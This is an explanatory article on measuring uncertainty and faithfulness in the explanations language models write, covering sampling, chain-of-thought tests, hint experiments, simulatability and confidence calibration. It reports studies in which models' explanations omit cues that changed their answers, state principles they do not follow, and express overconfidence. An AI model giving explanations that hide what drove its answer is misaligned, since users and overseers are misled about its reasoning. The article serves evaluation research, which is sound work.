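# Uncertainty in the explanations that language models write, and how to measure it

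## Explanations written by language models and what can be uncertain about them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions. If a user asks why the model gave an answer, or asks for its working, the model writes what researchers call a natural language explanation. Most older ways of explaining a model's behaviour need access to the model's internal numbers. Natural language explanations have the practical advantage that anyone who can type a question can get one, even from a company that keeps its model closed.

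A language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and the explanation can be wrong in all the same ways. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that a model can state a wrong conclusion in fluent, authoritative prose, which makes it hard for readers to know when to defer to it. Readers would like the explanation to come with some measure of how uncertain it is.

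For years researchers measured uncertainty only in language models' answers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) was one of the first attempts to measure it in their explanations. A small arithmetic problem from that paper will serve as the example throughout. The problem states that "Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven" and that Jake has 17, then asks how many Steven has. The answer is 28. The problem is slightly tricky because the word "fewer" suggests subtraction, but the solver has to add.

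### How a model produces text, and why it varies

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as its input.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is τ, its probability is

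pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Suppose a model has written "Steven has" in the last step of the peaches problem, and only three continuations are possible: "17" (the start of "17 + 11 = 28"), "28", and "more" (as in "more peaches than Jake"). Let their scores be 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "17" | "28" | "more" | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
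| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 bits |

At a low temperature, most of the probability goes to the most likely token, and raising the temperature spreads it more evenly. The last column measures this spread as predictive entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all the candidate tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens have half each, and 1.58 bits when three share it equally. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, whether or not the choice of token affects the answer. In this example all three continuations lead to the same answer, 28, so the 1.20 bits at temperature 1 reflect only uncertainty about phrasing.

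Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so sampling one different token early on can change the rest of the explanation. This is the main reason the same question yields different explanations. Rewording the question can also change the explanation. "How many peaches does Steven possess?" requires the same reasoning as the original question, but the model receives different tokens and computes different scores from them.

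Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model always take the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), but its output can still vary between runs. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

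The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model picks. When the engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The effect matters more for models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and change how often the model is right.

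Users can no longer adjust the temperature of some current models. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic instructs developers to leave temperature out of their requests. For an earlier model in the same line, the cloud provider AWS permits only a temperature of 1.0 or none, according to its page *Claude Fable 5*. Users can still ask these models the same question ten times and compare the explanations, but they can't test how the explanations change with more or less randomness.

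### What the explanations look like

The best-known form is the chain of thought, in which the model writes out steps before it gives its answer. Tanneru and colleagues prompt the model for numbered steps and a confidence level for each. In their sample response, the model uses steps 1 and 2 to repeat from the question that Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven and that Jake has 17. In step 3 it adds the two numbers to get 28, without explaining why they should be added. It gives every step a confidence of 100%.

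A model can also explain its answer after giving it. For example, the user gets "28" and asks why, and the model then writes a justification. Because the model takes its own earlier text as input, steps written before the answer may have helped to produce it, but a justification written afterwards cannot have. Whether the earlier steps did help is a question of faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer.

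A token importance explanation is a list of the words in the question that mattered most for the answer. In one of their prompts, Tanneru and colleagues ask for a score for each word, with the scores adding up to 100. The sample response for the peaches problem gives "Jake" 20, "Steven" 20 and "peaches" 60, then the correct answer of 28, with 100% confidence. The list leaves out "fewer", 11 and 17. Nobody could solve the problem without those, whereas replacing "peaches" with "plums" would not change the answer. A careful reader should therefore not believe the explanation, even though the answer is right and the model is confident.

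Tanneru and colleagues could read every step their models wrote. This is often impossible with the leading models of late 2026, which reason at length before they respond, because the companies don't release the raw reasoning. OpenAI instead offers a summary to developers who ask for one. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, its documentation for the equivalent feature in Claude, that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought. The text is a summary written by a different model, and many Claude models return no summary by default.

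This complicates measures of uncertainty that rely on reading the steps. If two summaries of the reasoning about Jake's peaches differ, the reasoning may have differed, or the summarising model may have worded the same reasoning differently. The explanation most users see is in the response itself, which the model writes after its hidden reasoning has probably settled the answer, so it is closer to a justification after the fact than to the chain of thought it resembles.

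### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the explanation

Answer uncertainty is how unsure the model is of its final answer, and explanation uncertainty is how unsure one should be of the explanation. The two can differ, which is easiest to see by imagining that we ask the peaches question many times and sort the results by whether the answer is right and whether the explanation stays the same. The cases below are invented.

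| | Stable explanation | Unstable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Every run reasons that Steven has more, and adds 17 and 11 to get 28. | One run adds. Another tries 26, 27 and 28 until the gap is 11. A third claims that "fewer" always means addition. All reach 28. |
| **Wrong answer** | Every run takes "fewer" to mean subtraction and gets 17 − 11 = 6. | One run subtracts and gets 6, and another multiplies and gets 187. |

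A model that misreads "fewer" in the same way each time gives consistent explanations, so repeating the question will not expose the error. A right answer with a shifting explanation is also hard to judge. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, observe that different lines of reasoning can converge on one answer while some of them contain inconsistencies or leaps of logic. Adding 11 to 17 and looking for a number 11 above 17 are both sound, so variation between them is harmless. An explanation that relies on the false claim about "fewer" reaches 28 only by luck. A score that measures only variation cannot distinguish harmless differences between sound explanations from differences caused by faulty reasoning.

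Tanneru and colleagues tested whether explanations are more stable when the answer is right. They used two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT, and 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of maths word problems and two of commonsense reasoning. For each model and dataset, they generated repeated chains of thought in two ways, by paraphrasing the question and by resampling at temperature 1, which gave 20 comparisons between right and wrong answers. They conclude that right answers come with more stable explanations. That may hold on average, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 4 of the 20 comparisons, all with InstructGPT on maths problems. In 6 of the 20, the explanations of wrong answers were, if anything, more stable. A sample of 100 questions is small and could miss a modest effect, but on this evidence a stable explanation is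 a weak sign that the answer is right.

Researchers can also easily measure a model's uncertainty about its answer when they mean to measure its uncertainty about its reasoning, or vice versa. Tanneru and colleagues define confidence as certainty about the reasoning in the main version of their chain-of-thought prompt, but as certainty about the answer in the version they print for the experiments with repeated explanations.

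### The problem stated formally

Write Q for the question, Qₑ for the instruction to explain, and M for the model. Given both, the model produces an answer A together with an explanation Aₑ:

M(Qₑ + Q) = A + Aₑ

Tanneru and colleagues define the task as finding a function UNC that takes an explanation and returns a number between 0 and 1. The definition doesn't specify how to compute that number. It could come from asking the model, comparing repeated explanations or using the token probabilities.

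A number between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the claims are correct. The definition does not require this. Suppose a model attaches 80% confidence, the example level in the researchers' prompt, to 100 different chains of thought. If about 80 are correct, the model is calibrated at that level; if only 55 are, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 70 of every 100 explanations are correct and the model attaches 70% to each one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which 30 to reject. A mathematically proven guarantee is a stronger requirement. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025), a paper with a confusingly similar title, no earlier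 work had offered one for natural language explanations.

Methods that compare explanations need a way to tell whether two differently worded steps mean the same thing. The usual tool is an entailment model, a separate and typically much smaller language model that estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. For example, it might output a probability of 0.96 that "Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake" follows from "Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven". Da and colleagues round that probability to 1 if it passes a threshold of 0.7 and to 0 otherwise, so a pair at 0.69 counts as complete disagreement and a pair at 0.71 as complete agreement.

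Whether two steps match can also depend on the direction of entailment. "Steven has 28 peaches" entails "Steven has more than 20 peaches", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. Tanneru and colleagues count two steps as matching only if each entails the other, so this pair would score 0. Da and colleagues use the same measure but require entailment in only one direction, so the pair would score 1 when the more specific sentence comes first.

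The papers also differ in what they score. Tanneru and colleagues score one explanation, the original, by comparing it with each of the repeats and averaging the agreement. They call the result uncertainty, even though a value of 1 means full agreement and so low uncertainty. Da and colleagues score the question by pooling all the explanations the model gave, without singling one out.

Suppose ten runs of the peaches problem produce nine explanations that agree completely and one that agrees with none of the others. If each explanation is scored separately, each of the nine matches 8 of the other 9 and gets an agreement of 0.89, while the remaining one gets 0. If the question gets a single score instead, for instance the average agreement over all 45 pairs, that score is 0.80 whichever explanation the user sees. The question-level score could help a developer decide which questions to send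 to a human, but it would badly mislead a user who received the one explanation that disagrees with the rest.

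## Why it is hard to say that an explanation is correct

Checking whether a model's confidence in its explanations is calibrated requires counting how many of them are correct, which in turn requires a definition of "correct". There are at least three possible definitions. An explanation can be correct in the sense that its statements are true and its steps are valid. It can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing or that it resembles explanations people wrote. Or it can be faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer.

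Each of these can hold without the other two, as some invented explanations of the peaches problem show.

| Explanation | What produced the answer | True and valid? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jake's count minus Steven's is −11, so Steven has 17 − (−11) = 28." | The model had memorised the answer. | Yes | Not to most schoolchildren | No |
| "Jake has 11 fewer, so take 11 from 17, which leaves 6." | The user had remarked that the answer was probably 6. | No | Yes, to a hurried reader | No |
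| "The word 'fewer' always means addition, so 17 + 11 = 28." | The model adds whenever it meets "fewer". | No | No | Yes |

The ordinary explanation, that Steven has more peaches and so 17 + 11 = 28, is true and plausible. Nobody can tell from reading it whether it is also faithful, because a model that had memorised the answer could write the same words.

Which property matters depends on the reader. A pupil doing homework needs true statements and valid steps. If a model rejects a woman's loan application, she needs to know whether her sex affected the decision, so the explanation has to be faithful. A plausible but unfaithful one could hide discrimination.

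Plausibility is the easiest of the three to measure, since researchers can ask people, but the result depends on whom they ask. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. The paper also cites studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. An uncertainty score that tracked plausibility would assign low uncertainty to those explanations.

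Plausibility doesn't seem to be a good stand-in for faithfulness. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found no detectable correlation between how faithful a set of highlighted words was and how well it matched the words people had marked. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.14.

### One answer, many explanations

A teacher can mark the answer to the peaches problem against a key, but not the explanation, because there are several sound ways to reach 28. Subjective tasks allow even more variety. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people who label hate speech interpret the same post differently and give different reasons. Comparing a model's explanation with a single human one therefore penalises valid alternatives.

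Faithfulness is hard to establish because a model can reach the same answer by many internal routes, and an explanation is faithful only if it matches the route the model actually took. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses questions that have the same answer by different routes. For example, when a model is asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, the answer is 2, counting the grape and the kiwifruit. If the researchers first alter the model's knowledge so that it treats a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, the answer is still 2, but the items counted are now the countertop and the kiwifruit.

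Researchers can't check an explanation directly against the model's real reasoning. They can record every number that an open model computes, but a single answer involves billions of them, and none is labelled as a reason. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) say a key limitation of their work is that they had no separate way to understand the model's real reasoning, so they could not know whether a chain of thought matched it. Some newer methods compare the chain with selected signals inside the model, but a match may cover only part of the computation, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Most tests therefore check for a consequence that a faithful explanation should have.

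### Cutting the chain short and inserting mistakes

If the written steps lead the model to its answer, removing or altering them should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues based two tests on this idea. In one, called early answering, they split a chain of thought into sentences and cut it off after zero sentences, then one, then two, and so on. At each cut, they asked the model for a final answer and checked whether it matched the one given after the complete chain. If the model answers 28 to the peaches problem without any steps, it did not need the steps to reach that answer.

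In the other test, a language model introduces a mistake into one sentence of the chain, and the model under study continues the reasoning from there. In one problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and reached 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the new chain reached 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, so the chain had clearly influenced the answer.

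The researchers summarized each test as a score between 0 and 1. The score is roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the positions of the cut or the mistake. The scores for one 175-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Task | Accuracy with chain of thought | Early answering | Inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
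| MMLU (exam questions) | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems the model often depended on its chain, and on the easy science questions it hardly did. Both tests are good at detecting reasoning that a model writes when its answer is already determined. They are less good at showing that an explanation is faithful. If the answer changes, the steps had some effect, but the model may also have relied on other things. The explanation may still be accurate if the answer stays the same, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, a model could add 17 and 11 internally before writing anything, and then write "17 + 11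 = 28". Its chain would fail the early-answering test even though it described the computation correctly.

An inserted mistake may also be too weak to justify a different answer. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, examined mistakes that an earlier team had inserted into chains of thought. In one chain, about wearing sandals in snow, the inserted mistake was that snow is warm and sticky. The next step, that sandals in snow can leave your feet cold and wet, was unchanged and still supported the same conclusion. Le and colleagues had a language model rate the strength of each mistake from 0 to 3, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with a person's. In all 16 datasets, more than half of the mistakes were rated 0 or 1. It is sensible for a model to keep its answer after such a weak mistake, but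 the test counts this against its explanation.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can also introduce a cause of the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 solved example questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A), and then a new question. When cues like this pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations hardly ever mentioned the cues.

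Later versions often use a more obvious hint. A tester asks the peaches question once unchanged and once with the remark "My professor thinks the answer is 6." If the answer switches from 28 to 6, the remark probably caused the switch, and an explanation that mentions only subtraction has left out the cause. This is about the strongest evidence of an unfaithful explanation that a test of outputs can provide, because the tester knows one thing that influenced the answer.

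The test covers only one thing, and it yields nothing when the model ignores the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because better models are misled by fewer hints, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

It is also hard to decide whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to the hinted answer, and judged the same explanations in three ways. A search for fixed phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to the search raised the figure to 82.6%, while using Claude Sonnet 4 as a single, stricter judge gave 69.7%. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B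 ranked first under one of those two methods and seventh under the other.

Young traces the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. For example, an explanation might begin "The professor suggests 6, but let me work it out" and then arrive at 6 by subtraction. This explanation mentions the hint but gives no sign that the answer depended on it.

Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation that leaves out the hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not be. The paper takes chains that the hint test has classed as unfaithful, replaces each entire chain with three dots, and counts the chain as faithful if the answer then changes. A chain that passes this test affected the answer, but someone reading it to find out why the model answered 6 would still not learn about the professor. Since a chain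 can help produce the answer and still be badly incomplete, it seems better to report both facts.

### Changing words in the question

A milder intervention is to insert a single word. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, a program puts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. If the answer changes and the explanation does not mention the new word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Suppose the peaches problem is changed so that Jake has 11 fewer *ripe* peaches than Steven, and the model replies that it can't tell how many Steven has. A faithful explanation should mention ripeness.

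This test also works only when the answer changes, and an explanation that repeated the whole question would always pass it. Sun reports that some critics go further and argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the computation that produced the answer also produced the explanation.

The natural test of a token importance explanation is to keep the words on the list, remove the others and see whether the model's answer stays the same. The result depends heavily on how the other words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", for which the highlighted words are "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model's score for a positive review is 0.78 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one. Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so the two highlighted words preserve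 (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the signal. Replacing them with words from other reviews gives a score of 0.61, which preserves only 0.39 of the signal.

The highlighted words were compared with 50 random sets of the same size to test whether they did better than chance. The highlighted pair beat 92% of the random sets under deletion and 68% under replacement. In the most extreme case, a Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figure fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under replacement, which is worse than random. These highlights came from the model's internal numbers rather than a written explanation, but anyone testing written lists must also choose between deletion and replacement.

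Neither deleting words nor replacing them is obviously the right way to test an explanation. Deletion leaves fragments unlike the text that models learn from, and replacement words can themselves affect the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may rely on what it learned in training, and that some models still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed. They also note that removing a comma can be enough to change an answer. So when changing a word changes the answer, the word's meaning may have had little to do with it.

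### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start from what a reader might gain from an explanation. If it reveals how the model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, and then has to predict the model's answer to a related question. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. Simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy, and the normalised version divides it by the largest improvement that was possible:

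normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers predict correctly 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% of the time with them. The gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, a net reduction of 30% in the observers' errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help overall, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

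This approach can give credit to an explanation that is false but faithful. For example, the model that wrote that "fewer" always means addition could be asked how many peaches Steven has if he has 11 fewer than Jake, who has 17. The right answer is 6, but an observer who has read the explanation will predict that the model will answer 28. If the model does follow its rule, that prediction will be correct.

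The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether or not a patient has heart disease, or whether or not an employee will soon leave. The related questions came from the same datasets as the originals and differed from them in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The observers were five language models, several of which were also among the 18 tested.

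Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Averaged over the models, the score was 43% on questions about diabetes and 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

The researchers also counted explanations that led all five observers to the wrong prediction, which they call highly misleading. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were of this kind, and the smallest models did worst. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The stated principle would have led any reader to predict that it would go straight on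 again.

A positive score may not mean that the explanations are faithful, because an intelligent guess at the model's reasons might help an observer just as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Scores fell in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

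The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. That counts against Herrewijnen and colleagues, who argue that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. But the difference is small. Around nine-tenths of the score remains when a different model writes the explanation, so most of what simulatability gain measures is information that another capable model could have supplied from the question and answer alone.

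The measure also works only on average. For one explanation, one related question and one observer, the gain can only be 1, 0 or −1, which is too coarse to show whether that explanation is faithful. Extending the measure from multiple-choice answers to free text remains an open problem.

### Accuracy in disguise, and variation between runs

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, object that tests based on changed answers may mostly measure how good a model is at the task. They studied a shortcut that Lanham and colleagues had used to compare models of different sizes, the share of questions a model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. A high share is supposed to indicate unfaithfulness, but a weak model that nearly always picks (A) will also give the same answer both times.

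To correct for a model's tendency to pick the same letter regardless of content, Bentham and colleagues divide the share of cases in which it gives the same answer with and without the chain of thought by the share in which it picks the same letter after they shuffle the options. Suppose a weak model keeps its letter in 90% of cases without the chain and in 95% after a shuffle. Its corrected score is about 0.95. A capable model might keep its answer in 80% of cases without the chain, but pick the same letter only about 25% of the time after a shuffle of four options, because it follows the content. Its corrected score is 3.2. Across three families of open models, the corrected unfaithfulness score rose closely in line with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

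The correction may have produced part of this relationship. Without it, R² was only 0.025, and the correction divides by a number that tends to be smaller for capable models than for weak models that favour one answer letter. But it can't explain the whole relationship, because Lanham and colleagues used no such correction, and their eight tasks fall in nearly the same order whether ranked from lowest to highest accuracy or from most to least dependence on the chain of thought.

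A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down has less need of its written steps. Early answering measures this need, so it is unsurprising that such a model scores lower. But steps the model doesn't need may still be faithful. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may hold the content of the steps in their parameters, in which case the steps could be both accurate and unnecessary. Early answering is still useful for comparing chains of thought on problems of similar difficulty, but a low score on an easy problem is weak evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

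The other objection, from Herrewijnen and colleagues, is that tests of faithfulness treat the output of a single run as definitive, although the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. Suppose a model answers 28 to the peaches problem in 90% of runs and 6 in the rest. Two runs will then disagree 18% of the time, even if nobody changes the question or the chain. If a tester inserts mistakes and sees the answer change in 20% of cases, the mistakes may have had almost no effect. Young ran his models at temperature 0, which reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it.

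Running a model many times shows how much its answers vary by chance, and some researchers have done this. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per question. Mayne and colleagues used one output per question for their main results, but then ran two of their models many times to see how much the variation mattered. They calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This observer would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with a measured score of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Chance variation therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the measured score and a perfect score for Qwen3-32B, and about a seventh for Gemma 3 27B.

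So the objection is sound, but it does not explain most of the unfaithfulness measured in these two models. The ceiling accounts only for variation in the answers, although a second run could also have produced a more or less helpful explanation.

### Whether the tests agree with one another

If these tests all measured faithfulness, even imperfectly, their results should mostly agree. Some do agree on average. The early answering and inserted mistakes tests rank the eight tasks that Lanham and colleagues studied in almost the same order. But those are two similar tests on one model, and a reader needs to know whether a particular explanation is faithful.

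Agreement at that level is poor. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a new test with older ones on one Llama model answering logic questions. The new test's correlation was about 0.10 with tests that alter the text, and 0.25 with a test that erases the knowledge behind a step from the model and checks whether the answer changes. The comparison was small because the tests are slow. The erasing test took about 25 minutes per question.

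Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied agreement between tests by training three small models to do better on one test and checking whether they also improved on others. When they trained on one of four tests that alter the chain of thought, the score on another of the four improved in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, where chance would give about 36. Training on the knowledge-erasing test improved scores on other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases. The tests seem to have something in common, but not enough for one to replace another.

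Tests that agree with each other could all be wrong together, so some researchers have tried to check them against known cases. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts labelled over 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* reports each test's agreement with these labels as kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On logic questions from four models, early answering scored between −0.15 and 0.13, and inserted mistakes between 0.06 and 0.30. Both tests are far from reproducing the experts' labels, although those labels are themselves judgments and not a record of what the models did.

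Zaman and Srivastava avoid relying on expert judgment by creating cases where they know which explanations are faithful. For example, they edit the facts stored in a model to make two versions, one with Berlin as the capital of France and the other with London. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, so a good test should score it higher for the first.

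They tried seven tests on two models and four kinds of question. Guessing would rank a pair of explanations correctly half the time, and no test beat that rate for both models on every kind of question. Early answering ranked 75% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for one model and 42% for the other. The most reliable test, which rewords the chain and checks whether the answer stays the same, did significantly better than guessing in 5 of 8 comparisons, but never ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly.

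Two features of the experiment make the tests look somewhat worse than they are. The alterations to the models' knowledge often failed for analogies between cities and countries, so the "known" cases of that kind were not really known. Ties also counted as failures, so simulatability gain, which has only three possible values for a single explanation, scored close to zero. Even so, an uncertainty score that predicts the results of early answering could fail to predict those of inserted hints or simulatability gain, and no test is yet reliable enough to show which result to trust.

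## Asking the model how confident it is in its explanation

The simplest way to measure explanation uncertainty is to ask the model for a numerical confidence score. This takes a single run and no access to the model's probabilities, so any user can do it.

### What the prompts request

Tanneru and colleagues ask the model for its confidence in each step of a chain of thought and an overall confidence with the final answer. For a token importance explanation, the model gives only one confidence for the whole list. In the peaches example, the 100% applies to all three word scores and to the omission of "fewer".

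Separate scores for the steps are more useful in principle, because a reader could use a low score to decide which step to check. But the prompt doesn't specify how the step scores relate to the overall score. If a chain has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An overall confidence of 95% would then be far too high for the chain, though it could still be right for the answer.

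It is often unclear whether the number describes the answer or the explanation. The prompt for word lists defines overall confidence as certainty about the importance scores, but its template puts the number directly after the answer, and another version omits the definition. In a later prompt, *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) asks for the confidence that each step is correct, but adds a note defining confidence as how likely the answer is to be true.

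None of these prompts covers whether the explanation is faithful. The model that adds whenever the word "fewer" appears, and explains that the word always means addition, should report close to 100% confidence in its answer, close to 0% that its explanation is true and close to 100% that its explanation is faithful. A user who sees only "100%" can't tell which of these it refers to.

Some newer prompts are clearer, but they ask about the answer rather than the explanation. The one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and has it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", to rate how likely that answer is to be correct. A prompt in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tells the model to review its thinking first, but still asks it to rate the answer. In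 *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), the model rates how likely an unfinished chain of thought is to end in a correct conclusion. That is closer to a score for the reasoning, although a chain with a false step should still get a high rating if it will reach the correct answer anyway.

The timing of the request matters too. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before the reasoning estimates whether the model will solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. If a model solves the peaches problem in nine runs out of ten, its stated confidence should be 90% before every run, but near 0% after the run that went wrong.

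Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on medical exam questions in Arabic and English. When the models had to explain before answering, the accuracy of Meditron 3, a medical model, fell from 58% to 34% in English, while Llama 3.3 gained four percentage points in Arabic. A limit of 70 tokens on each response may have caused part of the fall. In many cases, a model wrote a medically plausible explanation and then chose the wrong letter, so a single confidence score could not have described both the explanation and the answer.

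### A score that hardly varies

Tanneru and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 94.46% across five datasets and both kinds of explanation, and individual scores were almost always 100%. Confidence was slightly lower for commonsense questions than for maths problems. They tested OpenAI models from 2023, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers conclude that the models were overconfident, but to show that, they would need to count the correct explanations as well as average the confidence scores. Their stronger objection is that a reader can't use identical scores to decide which explanations to trust.

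Suppose 80 of 100 explanations are right. The model reports 100% confidence in 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, and 90% in the other six. A reader who rejects everything below 100% discards four right explanations and two wrong ones. Of the 94 that remain, 81% are right, up from 80%.

AUROC is a common measure of how well scores separate right explanations from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right explanation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the example, the right explanation scores higher with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and ties with probability 0.86, so AUROC is 0.095 + 0.86/2 = 0.525.

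### Stated confidence in newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly measured stated confidence in answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and, with one exception, underconfident on easier science and reading questions, a pattern also found in people.

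One of the six sets allowed an unusually exact check because US life tables supply the true probabilities. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which they will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34%, when the true figure was 9.6%. Over all margins, the stated probability averaged 53.5% for the five reasoning models, against a true 54.2%, and 66.5% for the six others, against a true 52.8%. Some reasoning models also gave finer-grained probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a round number in 18% of its responses, compared with 100% for GPT-4o.

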